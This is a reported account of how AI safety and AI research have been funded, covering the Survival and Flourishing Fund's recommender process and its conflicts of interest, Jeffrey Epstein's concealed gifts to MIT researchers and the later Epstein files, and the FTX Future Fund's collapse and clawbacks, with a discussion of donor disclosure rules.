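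SFF's founders also have ties to grantees. Andrew Critch, who set up SFF with Tallinn's support, is president of BERI, which received $549,000 in general support in 2026. There is no published evidence that he took part in that decision. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and his money supports METR, which tests Anthropic's models, and Encode, which has campaigned against OpenAI. As an FLI director, he also votes on its positions on AI companies, under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other four directors.

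SFF publishes more about its grants than the law would require of almost any charity. For 2025, it lists each recipient, the amount each track recommended, any matching terms, and any grants that a recommender wanted to disown publicly. At least two recommenders disowned a $667,000 grant to Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) also reports how the program would have allocated another $5 million or $15 million, so that other donors can use the advice. The additional $15 million would have included $1.2 million more for METR.

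Rejected applications stay confidential, and so do the recommenders' curves unless a recommender chooses to share them. The announcement does not include Tallinn's curves for the recommenders. Outsiders can therefore see the result in detail but cannot recalculate it or tell how much Tallinn changed at the end.

### Advice or power

Recommenders in the S-Process only advise, and neither they nor applicants could legally force Tallinn to follow a recommendation. He decides how much money to offer and how much weight each recommender gets, and he can change the final amounts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says openly that funders may also make grants that the process did not endorse.

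An adviser has some power if the donor usually follows the advice. Tallinn could hardly investigate about ninety recipients himself, and a group he would never have noticed can get several hundred thousand dollars because one recommender argued for it. Speculators have the firmest power of anyone but the funder, because a recipient keeps the difference if its speculation grant turns out to be larger than the later recommendation. In 2025 the Secure AI Project received $520,000 this way, although the recommenders later settled on $383,000. But such excess payments totalled only $590,000, less than 2 per cent of the round.

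The method spreads judgement more widely than a small permanent staff would, because recommenders change from round to round and need not agree. An applicant who fails one year may find a supporter the next. The method does not protect against the donor losing interest, since the money for future rounds still belongs to him. Tallinn could guard against this by putting several years' money into an independent charity and letting its board choose the recommenders, but he would then be in Buterin's position if he disliked the results.

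## Gifts from Jeffrey Epstein and from FTX

AI researchers have twice in recent years had to answer for gifts they had accepted. After the financier Jeffrey Epstein pleaded guilty to sex offences involving a minor, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) took $750,000 from him and hid his name. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, openly gave money to AI safety groups in 2022. It went bankrupt that November, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of defrauding its customers.

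### Epstein's gifts to MIT

Epstein's donations became a scandal in the summer of 2019, when federal prosecutors charged him with sex trafficking and he died in jail. MIT's governing body hired the law firm Goodwin Procter to find out what had happened. Three of the firm's lawyers, Braceras, Chunias and Martin (2020), in *Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein’s Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology*, drew on interviews with 59 people and more than 610,000 emails and other documents. They found ten gifts:

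| Date | Amount | Whose work it supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $100,000 | Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research |
| June and December 2012 | $100,000 | Seth Lloyd, a professor of mechanical engineering and physics |
| May 2013 | $100,000 | Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab, to use as he chose |
| November 2013 | $150,000 | Joscha Bach, an AI researcher at the Media Lab |
| July and September 2014 | $150,000 | Bach |
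| 2015 and 2017 | $125,000 | Neri Oxman, a Media Lab professor |
| June 2017 | $125,000 | Lloyd |
| **Total** | **$850,000** | |

Minsky and Bach received $400,000, a little under half of what Epstein gave MIT. Epstein made the gift to Minsky four years before his first arrest, in a year when the two men organised an AI conference together, and MIT had no obvious reason to refuse it.

Epstein pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 and served 13 months in jail. Other universities then turned his money down, so he used the 2012 gifts as a test. Epstein told Lloyd he would send two payments of $50,000 "to see if the line jingles". When Lloyd told MIT's staff to expect a donation, he gave them the name of Epstein's assistant. The lawyers concluded that Lloyd did this to keep MIT from checking the donor, and Lloyd admitted he had been "professionally remiss".

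The trick worked for only a week, until MIT asked the assistant for a letter confirming the gift and she replied that the donor was Jeffrey Epstein. Nobody handling the gift recognised the name, and MIT's president, Rafael Reif, signed a thank-you letter, one of about 500 that year. In November the fundraising office found Epstein's conviction in a routine check and noted it in the donor database, but did not tell any senior official. The second $50,000 arrived two weeks later.

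### The decision to accept small, anonymous gifts

Ito met Epstein at a conference in February 2013, and that May Epstein sent him $100,000. This time staff asked questions, and the matter reached three vice-presidents: Jeffrey Newton, who ran fundraising; Gregory Morgan, the general counsel; and Israel Ruiz, the treasurer. Newton at first intended to return the money. Ito objected and, as Newton remembered it, suggested that Epstein could swap donations with someone else's foundation to conceal the money's source.

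In late June the three agreed to keep the gift and to accept more from Epstein, provided that future gifts were unrestricted, fairly small and anonymous, and that Epstein did not publicise them. Newton's office then relabelled the gifts Epstein had made since his conviction as "anonymous" in the database. Nobody the lawyers interviewed could remember MIT doing this for any other donor who hadn't asked for it.

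The reasoning was that research would benefit while Epstein got no help with his reputation and no influence over MIT. Several people who advised Ito made a broader version of this argument, that society gains when bad people's money goes to good uses. The plan depended on Epstein keeping quiet, but his websites listed MIT among the recipients of his money, and in 2014 his foundation issued press releases claiming credit for two MIT projects he had not funded. When a Reuters reporter asked about the relationship in January 2015, the Media Lab denied those two claims and did not mention the real gifts.

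The other conditions also weakened. In late 2013 Ito understood "small" to mean hundreds of thousands of dollars. A year later Ruiz told him that anything under $10 million would be acceptable, and in 2017 the limit was $5 million a year, though Epstein never gave more than $150,000 at once. Gifts were also supposed to be unrestricted, but the next three all supported Bach, whom Epstein had introduced to Ito. Braceras and colleagues found that the Media Lab hired Bach "in large part because Epstein subsidized the cost". Epstein had therefore influenced an academic appointment within months of a decision meant to prevent this kind of influence.

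He also got access to the campus, which he visited at least nine times between 2013 and 2017 to discuss research with professors. The lawyers found no evidence that anyone in the central administration knew about the visits.

### Who knew

Morgan, Newton and Ruiz knew about Epstein's gifts and his conviction, as did many of the Media Lab's staff. Some of the staff called him "Voldemort" and repeatedly warned Ito about him, starting in March 2013.

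The lawyers concluded that Reif did not approve the gifts or know about them when MIT accepted them. Some evidence casts doubt on this. Reif wrote "Epstein – Joi Ito" on the agenda of a meeting in April 2015, and in August 2019 he emailed Ruiz that he remembered the senior team's conversations. The lawyers thought that any such discussion had been too brief for Reif to learn what Epstein had done, and several colleagues said they would have remembered the words "sex offender". This explanation is plausible, but it relies on people's memories of meetings more than four years earlier.

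The relabelling kept the facts even from people who looked for them. In 2016 Ito asked Robert Millard, who chaired MIT's governing board, to help him raise money from Epstein. Millard asked for MIT's file, and the fundraising adviser who checked the database found no record of past gifts. Millard did not help, and he warned Ito that "anonymous" was "not the same as secret". An anonymous donor asks the institution not to publish their name, but MIT was hiding Epstein's name for its own benefit.

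In February 2019 the Media Lab's staff began returning a $25,000 gift from Epstein before asking Ito. One staff member pointed out to him that the lab had just given a prize to the founders of the #MeToo movement.

### What changed at MIT

Ito resigned in September 2019. When the report came out the following January, MIT put Lloyd on paid leave, partly because of a further $60,000 that Epstein had given him in 2005 or 2006. According to MIT News, Lloyd acknowledged that he had put that money in his own bank account without telling MIT.

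The three vice-presidents had broken no rule on controversial donors because MIT had none. Its officials had considered draft policies in 2012, 2013, 2014 and 2018 but adopted none of them. In its response to the report, MIT's Executive Committee called for a clear gift policy, an accurate donor database, and better ways for staff to raise concerns. Two faculty committees were already working on gifts and donors. MIT Technology Review's *Epstein update* (2020) reported that MIT would give $850,000, the amount it had received from Epstein, to charities for victims of abuse.

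### What his foundations' filings showed

Epstein gave money through several foundations, and how much the public could learn about a gift depended on which foundation made it. He publicised the J. Epstein Virgin Islands Foundation most, but its finances were the hardest to see. The New York Times' *Jeffrey Epstein's Charity* (2019) found that the foundation lost its tax exemption in 2008 and that its only public Form 990 was a single page from 2002 that listed no grants. A Wikipedia editor apparently connected to Epstein wrote that it gave away $200 million a year, but records the newspaper obtained by suing in the Virgin Islands showed about $16.6 million of donations over 18 years, less than $1 million a year.

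Epstein's exaggeration of his giving helped him at MIT. Ito said in March 2013 that Epstein had given more than $30 million to Harvard, and Newton mentioned a $25 million centre at Harvard when he asked his colleagues what to do. NBC News could confirm only $6.5 million to Harvard, from 2003, in *Charities say they never got the donations Jeffrey Epstein claims he made*.

Gratitude America, another of his foundations, did file returns, which reported $1.84 million in grants from 2015 to 2017, including $150,000 to MIT. The MIT total fits the lawyers' findings, since MIT received $125,000 for Lloyd in 2017 and apparently $25,000 for Oxman. A public tax return had therefore disclosed gifts that MIT was hiding. Reporters had found the return by April 2019, when The Harvard Crimson mentioned MIT among the foundation's recipients, months before MIT's ties to Epstein became widely known.

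Those returns also show that the named donor may not be the original source of the money. The New York Times reported that Gratitude America received $10 million in 2015 from a company tied to the investor Leon Black and gave away less than a fifth of that amount in the next few years. Some of the money MIT recorded as Epstein's may have originally come from Black.

Even a filed return could be wrong. Nonprofit Quarterly reported that Gratitude America listed $75,000 for the Cancer Research Wellness Institute, whose president told a reporter that it had never received a gift that large. NBC asked 56 supposed recipients, drawn from Epstein's press releases and his foundations' returns, about their gifts. Of the 24 that answered, ten had no record of one. Foundations report their own grants, so readers should check the lists against recipients' records where they can.

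In 2015 New York's attorney general came close to exposing the Virgin Islands foundation. His office asked why it had not registered as a charity in the state, since its website gave a New York address. Reuters' *Jeffrey Epstein Charity Eyed by N.Y. Prosecutor Eric Schneiderman* reported that Epstein's lawyer blamed a contractor for the address and said the foundation did no charitable work in New York. The lawyer also gave the office an IRS letter from 2000 confirming the foundation's tax exemption, without mentioning that the exemption had ended. The office closed its inquiry. The IRS's list of exempt organisations is public, so officials in New York or at MIT could have discovered in minutes that the foundation was no longer exempt.

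### Payments that came to light in 2025 and 2026

Scientific American's *Jeffrey Epstein E-mails Reveal Depth of Ties to High-Profile Scientists* (2025) reported that a congressional committee released about 20,000 pages of Epstein's emails and other documents in November 2025. The Justice Department released many more in early 2026. Many scientists appear in these documents, but that alone does not show that they took his money. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at MIT, appears 26 times. Michigan Public's *Philanthropy in science has little oversight. Jeffrey Epstein exploited that* (2026) reports that an intermediary offered him research funding in 2010 and that he refused it after his mother warned him about "getting sucked into this slime machine".

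The files add most to what is known about Bach. Briefly's *San Francisco AI exec had kids' Menlo Park tuition paid for* summarises a report by the news site SFGATE that he accepted tens of thousands of dollars for flights, rent and his children's private school, on top of research funding. The Ink's *Epstein’s mind concierge* describes him forwarding school bills and his monthly rent of $6,500 to Epstein, who "ostensibly paid" the school fees. The forwarded bills show what Bach asked for, but only bank records would prove that Epstein paid them. Neither account establishes that the money changed Bach's research.

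Ben Goertzel, a longtime researcher in artificial general intelligence, published his own accounts after his emails appeared. *Goertzel vs Epstein* lists about $360,000 from Epstein between 2001 and 2016, made up of a $100,000 fellowship in 2001 and about $260,000 from 2009 onwards. This contradicts Goertzel's statement that about $100,000 came after Epstein's 2008 sentence and the rest before.

Most of Epstein's later payments were small, such as $3,000 for drinks and snacks at a conference. But three of them, totalling $100,000, supplied the private contribution that Goertzel needed to qualify for research grants from the Hong Kong government, which then provided the money.

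Goertzel says that Epstein never tried to control his research and that he mostly ignored Epstein's suggestions. Recipients are not the best judges of their own independence, but no published evidence contradicts him. Goertzel recalls Epstein proposing that deception was the core of all intelligence. In August 2013, Ito, who was trying to raise more money from Epstein, suggested that Epstein fund a centre at MIT on deception in evolutionary biology. The subject seems chosen to please Epstein. He never paid for the centre, so the episode shows only that his interests could influence a proposal.

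### The FTX Future Fund

Bankman-Fried gave far more openly than Epstein. EA Forum's *Future Fund* (2022) describes the Future Fund as a creation of the FTX Foundation. The fund opened in February 2022 to support ambitious projects for humanity's long-term future. It was a programme of the foundation, not a separate charity, and it invested in companies as well as making grants. Reducing the dangers of AI was one of its main interests.

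In its first public report, the Future Fund announced web pages listing its public grants. By the end of June 2022, it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. No law required it to publish so soon. If the foundation had reported those grants on a 2022 tax return, the return might not have been due until November 2023, a year after the fund collapsed.

The fund also experimented with "regranting". It gave budgets to independent, part-time grantmakers, called regrantors, because large funders often fail to notice good projects. The Future Fund started by inviting 21 people, each with a budget of $250,000 to a few million dollars to spend within about six months. Together they controlled at least $5 million. Jaan Tallinn's fund also spreads decisions among outside recommenders, but a program combines their judgements, while each regrantor had a separate budget.

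Regranting made it easier for unknown researchers to get money quickly. It also meant that an applicant might deal mainly with a regrantor who knew the field well but knew no more about FTX's accounts than the applicant did.

The fund's staff resigned together on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. They wrote that they had fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the business that funded their grants, and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Researchers who had hired people or left jobs because they had been promised a grant had to find the money elsewhere.

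### How clawback works

Groups that had already received their grants risked having to return the money. When a company goes bankrupt, its remaining property passes into an estate, which managers run under court supervision for the benefit of everyone the company owes. The estate can "claw back" some payments the company made before it failed. Federal law reaches back two years, and state laws often reach further.

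A bankrupt company's estate can recover a payment if the company made it to cheat its creditors. It can also recover a payment, even an honest one, if the company was insolvent and did not get fair value in return. Donations are especially exposed to this second ground. A supplier who sold FTX computers at a fair price, without knowing about the fraud, can normally keep the money, but an equally unaware charity usually has no such defence because it gave FTX nothing in exchange. In 1998 Congress protected many charitable gifts by individuals, up to 15 per cent of the donor's yearly income, but not gifts by companies.

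The two-year period ran from November 2020 to FTX's bankruptcy, so it covered the whole life of the Future Fund. The estate still had a claim to money that recipients had spent or given away. Fortune (2023) reported that many politicians who had received FTX money gave it to charities after the collapse. Others set it aside in case the estate asked for it, which was safer because those who had given it away might have had to pay the same sum again.

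The estate pursued AI groups along with other recipients:

- **Center for AI Safety.** FTX transferred at least $6.5 million to this research and advocacy group in 2022. In October 2023 the estate asked the court for a subpoena to obtain its payment records and contracts, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023).
- **Alignment Research Center.** This group, which Paul Christiano founded, said that it would return its whole grant of $1.25 million because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors.
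- **Effective Ventures.** This pair of charities, one American and one British, housed many projects connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good. They agreed in late 2023 to pay about $26.8 million, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

A court-appointed examiner reported in 2024 that the FTX estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing them. Some groups that had received less than $50,000 also got letters demanding repayment. A bankruptcy lawyer could cost them a large part of the sum in dispute, so many had good reason to settle even if they thought they might win.

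The estate's deadline for suing passed in November 2024. After that, it could probably bring new suits only against recipients that had agreed to extend the deadline.

The FTX estate had a strong moral case, as well as a legal one, for recovering the grants. FTX's customers had not chosen to fund AI research, and a charity has no better claim to their savings than they do. But repayment fell hardest on groups that had done what they promised and spent the grant on salaries. By contrast, Epstein's money was a tiny part of MIT's budget, and MIT chose when and how to give up $850,000.

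### What disclosure rules could have caught

Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who studies philanthropy, told Michigan Public that private universities should have to disclose each donor, the amount and any restrictions or intentions attached to the gift. A law requiring this would have ruled out the compromise of June 2013. Morgan, Newton and Ruiz would have had to accept Epstein's money openly or refuse it, and they would probably have refused, given how worried they were about the publicity.

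Existing law lets universities, like other public charities, keep donors' names from the public. A narrower disclosure rule, covering only donors who supply much of a charity's income, would have missed Epstein. He gave MIT $850,000 over 15 years, while the university received more than $600 million in donations in its 2019 financial year alone. A threshold low enough to include him would also expose many ordinary donors who have good reasons for privacy.

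A university could instead publish the source of any gift that supports a particular researcher. Readers of research have most reason to want this information. This policy would have covered all of Epstein's gifts to MIT except the $100,000 for Ito to use as he chose.

None of these rules would cover money that never passed through the university, such as Lloyd's $60,000 or the payments for Bach's household. Epstein also put $1.25 million into two of Ito's private ventures, more than he gave MIT in total. Ito was therefore arguing for a donor who was also investing in Ito's businesses. Universities can find such money only by requiring staff to report their outside finances and checking the reports.

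Donor disclosure would have achieved almost nothing in the FTX case, because the fund already used its donor's name in its publicity. Even a private foundation's tax return does not show how its donors got their money. Reliable audits of FTX and of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, might have shown that customers' deposits were missing. Investor protection and financial regulation, rather than charity law, are meant to produce that kind of information.

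### What recipients could have checked

A web search was enough to find Epstein's conviction, and MIT staff did that search several times. But MIT lacked someone with the authority to refuse the money and no interest in receiving it. It moved partway towards this in 2015, when it transferred responsibility for accepting gifts from the fundraising office to the treasurer's office, though the treasurer was Ruiz, who had helped make the original decision.

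Small gifts are especially likely to escape scrutiny. Jeffrey Flier, a former dean of Harvard Medical School, told Michigan Public that big universities often vet only their biggest donors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recalls that the institute accepted $50,000 from Epstein in 2009 for a project it was sponsoring, and that nobody noticed the name. By his account, when Epstein offered $300,000 in 2016, the institute's staff looked into him and turned him down.

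Yudkowsky doubts that nonprofits should routinely investigate donors, because investigations take up their leaders' time and very few donors use gifts to cover up crimes. He is probably right about full investigations. But a search for a donor's name takes a few minutes, and a charity could reasonably do one for every gift above, say, $10,000.

No such search would have exposed FTX. Professional investors with access to its executives had put well over $1 billion into the company without discovering the fraud, and a research group with ten employees could hardly have done better. The group could still have limited the damage by asking which company or charity would send the money, keeping part of the grant in reserve, and not hiring on the basis of promised money. A grant from an independent charity that already holds the cash is safer than one that depends on a company continuing to succeed.

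These precautions leave less money for research, because some of it has to be held in reserve. Applying to several funders would also have helped, but AI safety groups had few to choose from even before FTX collapsed, and afterwards most of these groups depended more heavily on Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.
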